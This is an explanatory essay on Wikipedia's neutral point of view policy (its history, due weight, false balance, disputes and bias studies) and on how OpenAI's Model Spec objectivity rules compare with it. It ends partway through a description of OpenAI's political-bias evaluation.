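# Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy as a model for chatbot answers

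## What does Wikipedia's neutrality policy require, and where did it come from?

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires its volunteer editors to describe disputes without taking sides. They must give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources.

Chatbots use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. When someone asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, or whether a minimum wage reduces employment, the answer has to include some views and give each a certain amount of space. Wikipedia has had a written rule for these choices since 2001. Researchers have proposed it as a standard for chatbots, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses closely similar wording in the published rules for its models.

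### Origins, 2000 to 2003

The idea is slightly older than Wikipedia. In 2000, the philosopher Larry Sanger drafted a rule called "Lack of bias" for Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia that relied on expert authors and peer review, where he was editor-in-chief. Under Nupedia's *Editorial Policy Guidelines* (2000), a reader should find it "very difficult or impossible" to tell which view the author held on any issue that experts disputed even slightly. Authors had to mention at least the opposing views that any significant minority of experts or "concerned parties" took seriously. Every party to the controversy had to be able to judge that the article had presented its views fairly. Authors could report which view most experts favored, but could not imply that the majority was right.

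Wikipedia began in January 2001 as an informal companion to Nupedia that anyone could edit. Neutrality became the English edition's first policy in February 2001, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), an article in the Wikipedia community's newspaper. Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Sanger, wrote the first statement of the policy, *NeutralPointOfView*, in a few short paragraphs. He wanted articles that supporters and opponents of an idea could agree on, though he conceded that some ideologues never would. For example, he wrote that an article should not argue that laissez-faire capitalism is the best social system, though he believed it was. He advised contributors to write about what people believe rather than what is true. Sanger added a note agreeing with Wales and pointing readers to the Nupedia rule.

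A much longer page followed, and Sanger dates his last draft of it to January 2002 in *Revive the original neutrality policy*. He quotes its central sentence, which says that editors should represent all sides fairly and "not make an article state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". An early copy of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy has almost the same sentence, along with the reasoning behind it. On a site that anyone can edit, someone who writes that a claim is true will eventually meet someone who changes the text to say it is false, and the two can revert each other forever. They can still agree on who believes what, even if they cannot agree on whether the claim is true.

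Editors therefore used attribution, which means stating an opinion as the view of a named person or group. In the early policy's example, "God exists" is an opinion, but "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists" is a fact. The policy counted anything that nobody seriously disputed as a fact, whether or not it was true. Editors could not avoid a dispute by adopting a middle position, because a middle position is also a view. They also had to practice "writing for the enemy", which meant presenting the best published arguments of people they disagreed with in a sympathetic tone, as if every position in the article were at least plausible.

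The early text already included, well down the page and as a qualification, the idea that competing views should appear in proportion to their support "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". The "or" left open which group's support to measure. An article on the efficacy of homeopathy would look very different if editors counted medical researchers than if they counted everyone with a stake in the matter.

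Wales narrowed the gap in 2003. Wales (2003), in *Crackpot articles*, a July message to a Wikipedia mailing list, answered an editor's question about some dubious physics articles. If the concept was valid, editors should repair the article. If it was a well-known crackpot idea, they should keep an article that identified it as one that leading scientists reject. For something that a lone crank had made up, he pointed to the page where editors voted on deletions. In September he gave the list a more general rule, which the policy page later took over in paraphrase:

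- If a majority holds a view, an editor should find it easy to support with commonly accepted reference texts.
- If a significant minority holds it, an editor should find it easy to name prominent adherents.
- If only an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in some side article. This applies even if the view is true and even if the editor can prove it.

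The rule requires evidence that any editor can produce and any other editor can check. It also sets a minimum level of support for views. Nupedia's authors had to include the views of any significant minority, and Wales now explained how to treat views with less support than that.

Editors' practice changed more slowly than the policy's wording. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023), a political scientist's history of the policy, calls the early interpretation "describe-the-controversy". Editors could use weak sources as long as they attributed them, and the article on homeopathy presented advocates' claims alongside critics'. Editors then wrote a guideline on reliable sources in 2005, one on fringe theories in 2007 and a stricter one on medical sources in 2008. By 2020, the homeopathy article opened by calling homeopathy pseudoscientific in Wikipedia's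 own voice.

Sanger now thinks the present policy contradicts the original, and the texts partly support him. The 2002 policy already called for covering views proportionately, but only as a qualification to a rule against taking sides. Today proportion is part of the definition of neutrality. The instruction to be sympathetic is also gone, and editors now aim for an impartial tone.

### The rules as they stand

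Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to cover every significant view that reliable sources have published on a topic "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Northwestern University and the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, quotes this definition in the same words that the policy page used in May 2024. The policy also keeps an older rule, "Articles must not take sides". In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger quotes that rule from the 2026 text, along with the clause that makes the policy non-negotiable, which says that neither another policy nor agreement among editors can override it.

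Johnson and colleagues count 126 language editions, out of more than 300, that have their own neutrality page. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short common standard for the rest. Risker explains that it would change nothing for the English edition, because the English policy already contains everything in the proposed standard.

Five working rules apply the definition to individual sentences.

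The policy tells editors not to state opinions as facts. An editor may not write that genocide is an evil action, even though hardly any reader would object, but may report that a named person called it the epitome of human evil. Attributing an opinion to "many people" is not enough, because that doesn't specify which people or how many. Sometimes an editor can replace the opinion with the fact behind it. For example, instead of calling someone the best baseball player of the period, which readers may dispute, an editor can report that the player had the highest batting average.

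Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors not to state seriously contested claims as facts. When reliable sources contradict one another, editors treat the conflicting claims as opinions and say who holds them.

The policy requires editors to avoid stating facts as opinions, as well as opinions as facts. Johnson and colleagues give the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round," which is true but misleading because it suggests that the matter is open. When no reliable source disputes a claim, editors state it directly and put the source in a footnote.

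These three rules are in tension, because an editor can take a side by attributing too little or make settled questions look unsettled by attributing too much. The right choice depends on whether reliable sources seriously disagree, so editors who argue over a single sentence often end up arguing over which sources count as reliable.

The policy requires nonjudgmental language. "Jim said he paid for the sandwich" is neutral, while "Jim claimed he paid" hints that he did not. However, the policy doesn't list forbidden words, and clarity can matter more than blandness. For example, "Boston Massacre" is an acceptable title because readers know the event by that name. Johnson and colleagues note that calling someone a dictator may be biased in one article and an accurate reflection of the sources in another. Careful wording is also not enough, because an editor can still slant an article through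 the choice and order of facts.

*Indicate the relative prominence of opposing views.* This last rule has done most to set Wikipedia's idea of neutrality apart from the everyday one.

### Due weight and false balance

Due weight is Wikipedia's term for giving a view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The policy's example of a breach is a sentence saying that, according to Simon Wiesenthal, the Holocaust was a program to exterminate the Jewish people, but that David Irving disputes this analysis. Wiesenthal was a survivor who spent his life tracking down Nazi war criminals, and Irving is a British author known for Holocaust denial. The sentence attributes both views and insults neither man, but a reader who knew nothing else would think that two commentators disagree and that the question is open.

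That is false balance: presenting a fringe view and a well-supported one as if they had equal standing. The attribution makes the conclusion of practically all historians look like one man's opinion, equal to Irving's. Under the policy, the extermination should be stated as fact. Irving's denial can still appear in an article about him or about Holocaust denial, which should make clear that historians reject it.

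Views with very little support in the sources can be left out of an article entirely. Wikipedia's article on the Earth does not directly mention that some people today believe the Earth is flat, because even a single sentence would give the belief more prominence than it has in the literature on the planet. The belief has its own article, which can cover its long history in detail as long as it also states the modern position that the Earth is round. Both articles give the belief due weight, because weight depends on the sources about each article's subject.

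Editors can give a view too much weight by covering it at length, placing it near the top of an article, setting it directly against a stronger view, or illustrating it with a picture. A biography can also give too much weight to one incident by including a run of news reports about it, even if every report is accurate. Where reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions and aim to treat them roughly equally.

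The policy gives each view space in proportion to its prevalence in reliable sources, by which Wikipedia means published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. The number of Wikipedia editors or members of the public who hold the view is irrelevant. A belief that a third of a country shares may therefore get little space in an article on the science it contradicts.

Two companion policies keep editors from getting around this. Under the verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable source, so even an editor who is certain that something is true must wait until such a source publishes it. The ban on original research, as Steinsson quotes it, requires sources that directly support the material, so editors cannot make their own case in an article. Both policies date from 2003 and grew out of trouble with fringe theories under NPOV.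 Together they mean that supporters of a view can increase its weight only by persuading the people who write the sources, not by arguing well for it on Wikipedia.

A reliable source can still be biased. A government's website may present only the official line, but as Johnson and colleagues point out, it is an excellent source for what that line is. Editors balance biased sources against one another and name them in the text. They judge reliability case by case and keep a running summary of past decisions on sources that come up often. For instance, they generally accept *Forbes* articles by staff members but not those by outside contributors. Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already documented, so if those sources neglect or slant a subject, a faithful summary will too.

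### How editors settle disputes

None of these rules applies itself. Whether a minority is "significant", or a dispute "serious", is a judgment, and editors often differ.

Steinsson describes the usual course of a dispute. An editor changes an article, and someone who objects undoes the change. The earlier version then stands until the editors reach consensus through public discussion on the article's talk page. Often they find a compromise wording. If they cannot, they can take the question to a noticeboard, where large numbers of editors who have never worked on the article can join the discussion. Wikipedia has separate noticeboards for neutrality and for the reliability of sources.

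Besides the noticeboards, the English edition has about a thousand administrators and an elected Arbitration Committee, which has had between 13 and 18 members. Both deal mainly with behavior. They can sanction editors who keep reverting each other, but they do not normally rule on what an article should say.

Editors resolve much of the disagreement by revising the text, before a dispute gets that far. Under the policy, bias alone is generally no reason to delete properly sourced material, and editors should first try to reword it or balance it with other sources. The early policy page describes an article on abortion that advocates were using in 2001 to trade barbs. Other editors replaced the exchange with a full account of the different moral and legal positions and the strengths and weaknesses of each. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn researchers against judging neutrality by single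 edits. A partisan may add a slanted but well-sourced paragraph, an opponent may add another, and the article can end up fairer than either paragraph. A chatbot's answer usually reaches the reader before any opponent can revise it.

Under the rules that Sanger quotes, consensus on Wikipedia is supposed to depend on the quality of the arguments, "as viewed through the lens of Wikipedia policy", rather than the number of editors on each side. In a formal discussion, an experienced editor may weigh the arguments and declare the result. Because the neutrality policy is non-negotiable, editors may not agree to set it aside, but they still decide by consensus what it requires in a given article. One editor, commenting under Risker's article, called the policy's exemption from consensus "ironic but mostly symbolic", and added that building consensus often ends up as a vote anyway.

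## How well has the policy worked on Wikipedia?

Critics of Wikipedia's neutrality make three complaints. Some say nobody can write from a neutral point of view, so the policy requires something impossible. Others accept the policy but say editors apply it with a political slant. Still others say the choice of acceptable sources decides most disputes before editors weigh anything. Each complaint needs different evidence. Counting slanted phrases, for example, cannot show whether neutrality is possible.

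### Neutral between which views?

Sanger wants Wikipedia to be far more neutral than it is, but he concedes that neutrality is relative. An encyclopedia of American politics can treat gun ownership as a constitutional right and still be fair to both sides of the American debate about restricting it. The same wording would look biased in an encyclopedia of British politics. A text is neutral only relative to a range of opinions that somebody has to choose.

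One article can still be fairer than another within a chosen range, which partly answers the complaint that neutrality is impossible. The policy itself asks editors to avoid bias only "as far as possible". No outside authority can tell researchers what an unslanted article on abortion would look like. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, got around this problem by comparing pairs of articles on the same topic from two encyclopedias, so they could tell which was more slanted without knowing the truth about the topic.

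Nothing in this reply says how to choose the range, and that choice is what Sanger objects to.

### Sanger's case and the problem of false balance

In his series "Nine Theses on Wikipedia", Sanger argues that editors abandoned the original policy. He says the phrases "significant views" and "reliable sources" now limit articles to one outlook, which he calls GASP (globalist, academic, secular and progressive). Where sources with that outlook agree, he says, editors state their view as fact, even if large parts of humanity disagree. For example, the article "Yahweh" describes the God of the Bible as an ancient Semitic deity of weather and war. Sanger says this is the view of secular professors of religion, and that the article leaves out religious scholars who reject it.

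He wants editors to attribute every disputed claim and to give competing views roughly equal space. An article could report that astronomers consider the flat-Earth theory pseudoscience, but could not call it that in Wikipedia's own voice. He would also delete the policy's passage on false balance, because he thinks anyone who calls a balance "false" has already decided which side is right.

Defenders of the current policy reply that equal treatment misleads readers about the state of the evidence. Wikipedia's early articles give some idea of what equal treatment produces. Steinsson rated the opening sections of 63 articles on topics linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, as they stood at the end of each year from 2001 to 2020. The five-step scale ran from presenting a fringe view without criticism to stating only the case against it, as fact. In the early years, articles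 typically described a controversy even where mainstream scientists overwhelmingly favored one side. Over time the articles moved toward rejecting the fringe view, and none moved the other way.

Steinsson and Sanger therefore largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was an improvement. Steinsson's sample can't settle how editors treat ordinary political disputes, because Steinsson chose topics with a fringe side.

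Sanger's objection to the term "false balance" is only partly right. Editors can give a view little space because few sources support it, without deciding whether it is true. But when they call a theory pseudoscience in Wikipedia's own voice, they take a side, and the defenders think they should.

Equal space also has a practical problem because someone must count the views. If five small groups reject a theory for five different reasons, equal space would leave the theory with a sixth of the article. Sanger accepts that space can follow support when there are many competing opinions, though he calls this an imperfect solution. He also accepts that Wikipedia cannot cover every crank's opinion, so his alternative would also need some version of due weight.

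In 2026 Sanger tried to recruit followers for a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" that would change the rules on representing viewpoints, and Wikipedia banned him. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) explains that he was banned for canvassing for support outside the site and for not being there to build an encyclopedia. Proposing the project was not an offense, so the ban has no bearing on whether his argument is right. Britta Gustafson, who wrote the article and has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, thinks the existing rules can produce balanced articles, but says this takes a great deal of research and patience, which less prominent articles don't consistently get.

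### Do editors apply the policy with a slant?

Greenstein and Zhu matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with articles on the same topics in *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which relies on experts, collecting both sets on the same day in June 2012. They searched the articles for 1,000 phrases that members of one party in Congress use more than members of the other, such as "estate tax" (Democrats) and "death tax" (Republicans). An article's slant is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican. Its bias is the size of the slant, regardless of direction.

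| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Partisan phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |

Individual articles ranged from about −0.6 to 0.6, so both averages are close to the center. Wikipedia leaned further toward the Democrats than *Britannica* and had twice the bias. Much of the gap comes from length, since a longer article has room for more partisan phrases. When Greenstein and Zhu controlled for length, the difference in bias fell from 0.074 to 0.023. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased than *Britannica*, though they call that difference barely meaningful. Wikipedia's articles on government were clearly more Democratic than *Britannica*'s, but its articles on immigration were slightly more Republican.

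Articles with more revisions were slightly less biased. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01. The average article had 1,924 revisions and was still biased.

It is also unclear how much the revisions themselves changed articles' slant, because the 2018 study compared different articles at one point in time. A 2012 study by the same researchers concluded, according to Wikipedia's article on its own ideological bias, that revision did little to change an article's slant, and that the average moved toward the center mainly because people wrote new articles that leaned the other way. However, Steinsson cites large-scale studies indicating that editors with opposing politics tend to produce moderate articles when they work together.

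In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) measured tone instead of vocabulary. The report, written for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, covers 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and institutions. Rozado took most of them from existing lists to limit his own discretion. He sampled up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each term from a 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo model then labeled each mention as positive, neutral or negative. Rozado scored these labels as 1, 0 and −1 and averaged them for each term. He collected 175,205 labels in total, including those for 24 control terms such as "Nelson Mandela" and "Joseph Goebbels".

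Wikipedia portrayed right-leaning names more negatively than left-leaning ones among recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors, journalists and news organizations, and among prime ministers of Western countries. Rozado calls the overall tendency "mild to moderate", though he also reports substantial effect sizes (gaps large compared with the spread of scores) in most categories. He found no difference for US think tanks and a negligible one for British members of parliament. When the model labeled emotions in a second round, it linked right-leaning terms more often with anger and disgust, and left-leaning ones more often with joy.

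Rozado concludes that Wikipedia is not fully living up to its neutrality policy. However, the policy requires coverage in proportion to reliable sources, which need not produce equal sentiment toward both parties. If a court convicts one senator of bribery while another serves without incident, an accurate encyclopedia will have more negative paragraphs about the first. Similarly, if reliable sources publish more criticism of one party's politicians, editors would break the due weight rule by making the sentiment equal.

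Rozado considers a related objection, that conservatives may make more negative statements, which Wikipedia then reports. He instructed the model to rate how the text treated the person, which reduces that problem but doesn't help when the text accurately reports bad news about them. The pattern extends across several countries and professions, so a few scandals probably can't explain it, but it could still reflect the sources as a whole. To test whether editors add a slant, a researcher would have to compare paragraphs with the sources they cite. Paragraphs that were more negative about one side than their sources would be good evidence that editors do.

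The labeling could also add its own slant. Rozado suspects that OpenAI's models have absorbed political associations, yet he used one of them to do the labeling. Swapping the names in the same paragraphs would show whether the labels depend on who is mentioned.

Rozado's evidence about the models comes from embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. He built embeddings from Wikipedia's text and measured how close each political term was to lists of positive and negative words. He did the same with an OpenAI embedding model, and the two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated. In his summary for City Journal, he calls this only a "slight similarity".

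OpenAI has acknowledged training earlier models on Wikipedia, so some influence is plausible. But Rozado grants that a hidden factor could have shaped both Wikipedia and the models. News coverage is an obvious candidate, since Wikipedia's editors cite it and AI companies train on it. He also notes that models show strong ideological preferences on political tests only after the later stages of training, in which people's ratings shape the models' answers. This suggests that Wikipedia is not the main cause of chatbots' political leanings, although he warns that models are hard to test before those stages.

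### Who chooses the sources?

If editors follow their sources faithfully, any slant in the choice of sources carries over into the articles. In 2017, editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact. Steinsson counts 38 more sources they ruled out in the next four years.

Editors' ratings of sources affect wording as well as content. Steinsson gives the example of a claim that *The New York Times* calls a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* does not. Under the early policy, editors would have attributed each description to the paper that used it. Now they rate the *Times* as reliable and the *Post* as unreliable, so they can call the claim a conspiracy theory in Wikipedia's own voice.

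Steinsson attributes this change to the departure of editors who favored looser sourcing. After losing early disputes, many of them quit or were banned for breaking the rules. Their opponents gained experience and numbers, and eventually won votes that the other side had once been able to block. Some who left complained of a liberal bias. The same rule can evidently produce very different articles depending on who stays to apply it. The Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules as the English one, but Steinsson reports that it gave credence to pseudohistory.

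Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) confirms that Wikipedia's list of questionable sources includes far more right-wing outlets than left-wing ones. The left-wing outlets on the list include *Daily Kos* and *CounterPunch*. Sanger sees the imbalance as evidence of bias. Wales replies that the right has more low-quality outlets, and suggests that right-wing billionaires should fund some better ones. The count is consistent with both explanations. Evidence that editors treat right-wing outlets more harshly than left-wing outlets with similar records of error would support Sanger's.

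Sanger's stronger point is that a strict hierarchy of sources can make articles slow to change. He says that scientists were seriously discussing a laboratory origin for COVID-19 by 2021, while a Wikipedia article still said in June 2025 that evidence did not support it. He would accept a much wider range of sources, including some blogs and tweets, as long as editors attribute disputed claims. Readers would then have to judge the sources themselves, which many use an encyclopedia to avoid doing.

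Elon Musk has set up a competitor to Wikipedia, Grokipedia, whose articles are written by AI. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta compares this to building a parallel league with its own rulebook after failing to sway the referees.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Wales had long defended Wikipedia against accusations of bias. In a *New York* magazine interview quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, he said it was "pretty hard" to find problematic examples. But in November 2025 he named the article "Gaza genocide" as one.

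The article was already locked because of disputes over its neutrality. It stated as fact, without attribution, that Israel's actions were the intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people. On the article's talk page, Wales proposed saying instead that various governments, organizations and legal bodies had either described the actions as genocide or rejected that description. The next day he told CNN that the article was one of the worst he had seen in a long time.

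*A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026), a December feature in *Noema* magazine, describes the uproar that followed. Wales has no special authority over articles, and one editor told him to "show your homework". Editors had already spent a long time weighing the evidence. The Wikipedia article relied on United Nations investigations, an association of genocide scholars and human rights groups, among other sources.

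Much of the disagreement is about whose views to count. The charge of genocide is plainly contested if editors count governments, but editors have a better case for stating it as fact if they count mainly scholars and investigators. The early policy left this choice open too.

Wales also proposed a stricter test. He told GZERO Media (2025) that editors should take a side in Wikipedia's voice only when the community is nearly unanimous, and that they do so "far more than we should". This brings him closer to Sanger on when to attribute a claim. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) reports that more than 40 advocacy groups urged editors and the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, to reject what the groups called censorship by the founders.

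Wilmot argues that people increasingly invoke neutrality and objectivity to remake the world rather than to understand it. The editors Wilmot interviewed did not consider themselves very political and felt loyal mainly to policies, facts and methods. Wikipedia's content matters more now that chatbots use it, since a change to one article may also change many chatbot answers.

Advocacy groups on both sides now make that connection or raise their own complaints. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, said in *Damage Done* (October 2026) that biased edits by banned editors remain unreviewed. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) lists some of the changes *Damage Done* covers, including the removal of testimony about sexual violence in the October 7 attack. A month later, Tech for Palestine accused the ADL and others, in *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), of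 a pressure campaign to control what people learn from Wikipedia and, through it, from AI. Complaints from both sides don't show that the articles are balanced, because an article can be unfair to one side and still annoy the other.

The Wikimedia Foundation has limited means of settling such disputes, since volunteers decide what articles say. Its work on neutrality includes a guide for researchers by Johnson and colleagues. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the foundation has also responded to political attacks, including charges of bias, by spending more on lobbying and expanding the team that protects volunteers from harassment. These measures may help editors work without intimidation, but the editors still choose the sources and wording.

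## How closely do developers' rules for chatbots follow the policy?

OpenAI's counterpart to the neutrality policy is a rule called "Assume an objective point of view" in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and to give each proportionate attention. Wikipedia gives its editors nearly the same instruction, but many of the details differ.

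| Question | Wikipedia's policy | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which views count? | Significant views in reliable sources | Significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support |
| How much space does each get? | In proportion to its prominence in reliable sources | In proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support |
| How should the text present a view? | In an impartial tone | With its strongest arguments |
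| What about loaded words? | Avoid judgmental language and name who holds an opinion | Avoid subjective terms, except in quotations or with a specific source |
| What about settled facts? | State them directly | State them directly, without "false neutrality" |
| What about moral judgments? | Attribute them, even on genocide | Usually take no stance, but call violations of fundamental human rights wrong |
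| Can anyone waive the rule? | No | Yes, users and developers can |

The resemblance goes back to the first Model Spec, in 2024, which shares the phrase "inform, not influence" with Wikipedia's policy. This doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Wikipedia, since journalists also talk about reliable sources and significant views. In a comment on the 2025 rule, OpenAI wrote that it drew on frameworks that emphasize fairness, balance and minimal editorial bias, and gave "scientific objectivity" and "deliberative discourse" as examples. The objectivity section does not mention Wikipedia.

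Whether or not developers borrowed the wording from Wikipedia, it raises the same problems of interpretation, starting with which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors have years of recorded decisions on that question, but OpenAI's objectivity section does not define "reliable".

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as separate default behaviors. In January 2025 the company deleted a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who described the change as an effort to "streamline" the paper and pointed to the Model Spec.

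OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists objectivity among the spec's user-level rules. Users and developers can switch off these rules only with an explicit instruction. Hints can override weaker rules, called guidelines. For instance, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

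Chatbots also face a problem that encyclopedias don't, because users reveal their own opinions when they ask questions. In the Spec of February 12, OpenAI (2025) says that the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. If someone asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president, it should decline to choose and offer to discuss both, rather than answer "I like whichever president you like!"

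The October 2025 version lets models try to change people's minds on request. A user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." should get a case for taxes instead of a polite refusal. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version has five core values, including honesty and support for people's ability to choose for themselves. Objectivity remains a default, but *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint. The model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it.

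The objectivity rule may be hard to combine with another change. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what a person wants. A model that has stored the fact that a user volunteers for a political party could reasonably use it to choose familiar examples, but it would break the rule if it slanted its account of a tax dispute toward the party. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

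### Weighing the evidence

Wikipedia's editors weigh a view by its prominence in reliable sources. OpenAI's models have to consider both how widely a view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, but the objectivity section does not explain how to combine the two. It also does not specify whose acceptance counts, and neither did Wikipedia's policy in its early years.

When much of the public rejects a well-established scientific finding, judging views by how widely they are accepted gives a different result from judging them by the evidence. For plainly factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, OpenAI says its model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. This rule is less helpful for questions that mix facts and values, which include most political questions.

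Weighing views by evidential support can also help a minority view. A model could give a sound new finding more attention than the published literature has, while a Wikipedia editor would have to wait for the sources to give it more. This difference matters in cases like Sanger's COVID-19 example. But readers can check a footnote more easily than a model's judgment of the evidence, and OpenAI asks for citations only "when appropriate".

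The instruction to present each position's strongest arguments is closer to Wikipedia's early policy, with its "writing for the enemy", than to the current one. It can also conflict with giving each view proportionate space. If a view deserves a tenth of a 200-word answer, the model has 20 words for its best case. A model that argues every position properly will tend to give them all equal space.

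### The example about taxes

The October 2025 Spec includes a sample answer to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The first 54 words give arguments in favor: higher taxes can pay for health care, education and infrastructure, and some people think them fair because the rich can afford to contribute more. The next 64 words give arguments against: higher taxes could discourage investment and innovation, and wealthy people may move their money abroad. The answer ends with a statement that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and values.

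This answer takes no side, and many readers would probably call it fair. But it has no figures or sources, and nothing in it shows that the near-equal split reflects how widely people accept each position or how good the evidence is. It attributes opinions to "some proponents" and "opponents", which Wikipedia's editors would have to replace with names. It also states as fact that the taxes can raise significant revenue, although the amount depends partly on how many rich people move their money, as opponents warn they will.

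The case against is entirely economic and leaves out the argument that people are entitled to keep what they earn, which some opponents would consider their strongest. A Wikipedia article could separate the factual question of how rich people respond to taxes from the question of fairness, and cite research on the first. A chatbot could do the same, but OpenAI's sample answer doesn't.

### False neutrality and moral judgments

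OpenAI wants straightforward answers, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when a question involves no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The right answer is yes, and a model that calls the question complex breaks the rule. False neutrality is broader than false balance because it includes inventing a dispute.

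Adding perspectives can make an answer worse. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI wants the chatbot to say yes warmly. It rejects an answer that recommends celebrating with a "critical, inclusive mindset" because this advice implies there is a correct way to celebrate.

These cases are easy because hardly anyone disagrees about them. In a hard case, someone first has to decide whether a valid opposing view exists, and that may be what people are arguing about. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec. He writes that their answers are overdetermined, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

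The clearest departure from Wikipedia's rule on moral judgments concerns genocide and slavery. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should clearly state that genocide is wrong when someone asks whether it is justified, and should be just as clear when someone asks whether slavery should be legal. This is partly because an article can describe a genocide in detail without answering a moral question, whereas a chatbot user may ask one directly, and a list of perspectives would then suggest that the answer is open.

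The exception applies to "fundamental human rights violations", and people disagree about those as well. Opponents of abortion appeal to a right to life, and supporters appeal to a woman's right to control her body. A model that applied the exception to either claim would take a side. OpenAI gives euthanasia as an example of a question on which models should generally take no stance, though people on both sides of that debate also appeal to rights. The exception would not settle the dispute over Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article either, because that dispute is about whether Israel's actions are genocide.

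### Switching the rule off

A chatbot user can set neutrality aside with a single request, which Wikipedia's editors cannot do even by agreement. Under the October 2025 Spec, models should generally argue for any position on request, such as limiting buildings in cities to three stories. They should even write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, although OpenAI's sample answer also mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused.

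A chatbot can reasonably offer a one-sided case on request. Someone preparing for a debate needs one, and knows it is one-sided because they asked for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that departing from objectivity requires an explicit override, so that any shift stays visible.

OpenAI generally allows developers to instruct its model to argue one side of an issue, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI's usage policies do prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

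ChatGPT itself has more protection. Its models must not let third parties' customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to conversations, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The promise does not cover accidental slant from training.

### What a chatbot lacks

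Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article in the same language at the same moment reads the same text. People who disagree about it can point to a sentence, look up who added it and argue about it in public.

Chatbot answers have no shared public text like a Wikipedia article. Two people can ask the same question and get different answers, and neither sees the other's. An answer has no revision history to show which sources shaped it or what an earlier draft left out. A user who objects may get a better answer, but the correction does not normally reach the next person who asks. Supporters of an opposing view cannot object, because they don't know the conversation took place.

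The rules are more open than the answers. OpenAI publishes its Spec with a changelog, invites public comments, and has changed the text in response. It compares the document to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and also needs interpretations and rulings. Wikipedia's editors produce something like case law on talk pages and noticeboards, where anyone can take part, while at OpenAI employees write the examples and approve the final changes.

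Developers have an advantage over Wikipedia's editors because they can retrain a model to change its answers on thousands of topics at once, and test the result before the public sees it.

### OpenAI's test for political bias

OpenAI published such a test in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Its researchers wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had versions ranging from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. Another model then graded the answers on five axes:

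- dismissing or belittling the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue and neglecting others
- refusing to discuss a political topic without a good reason

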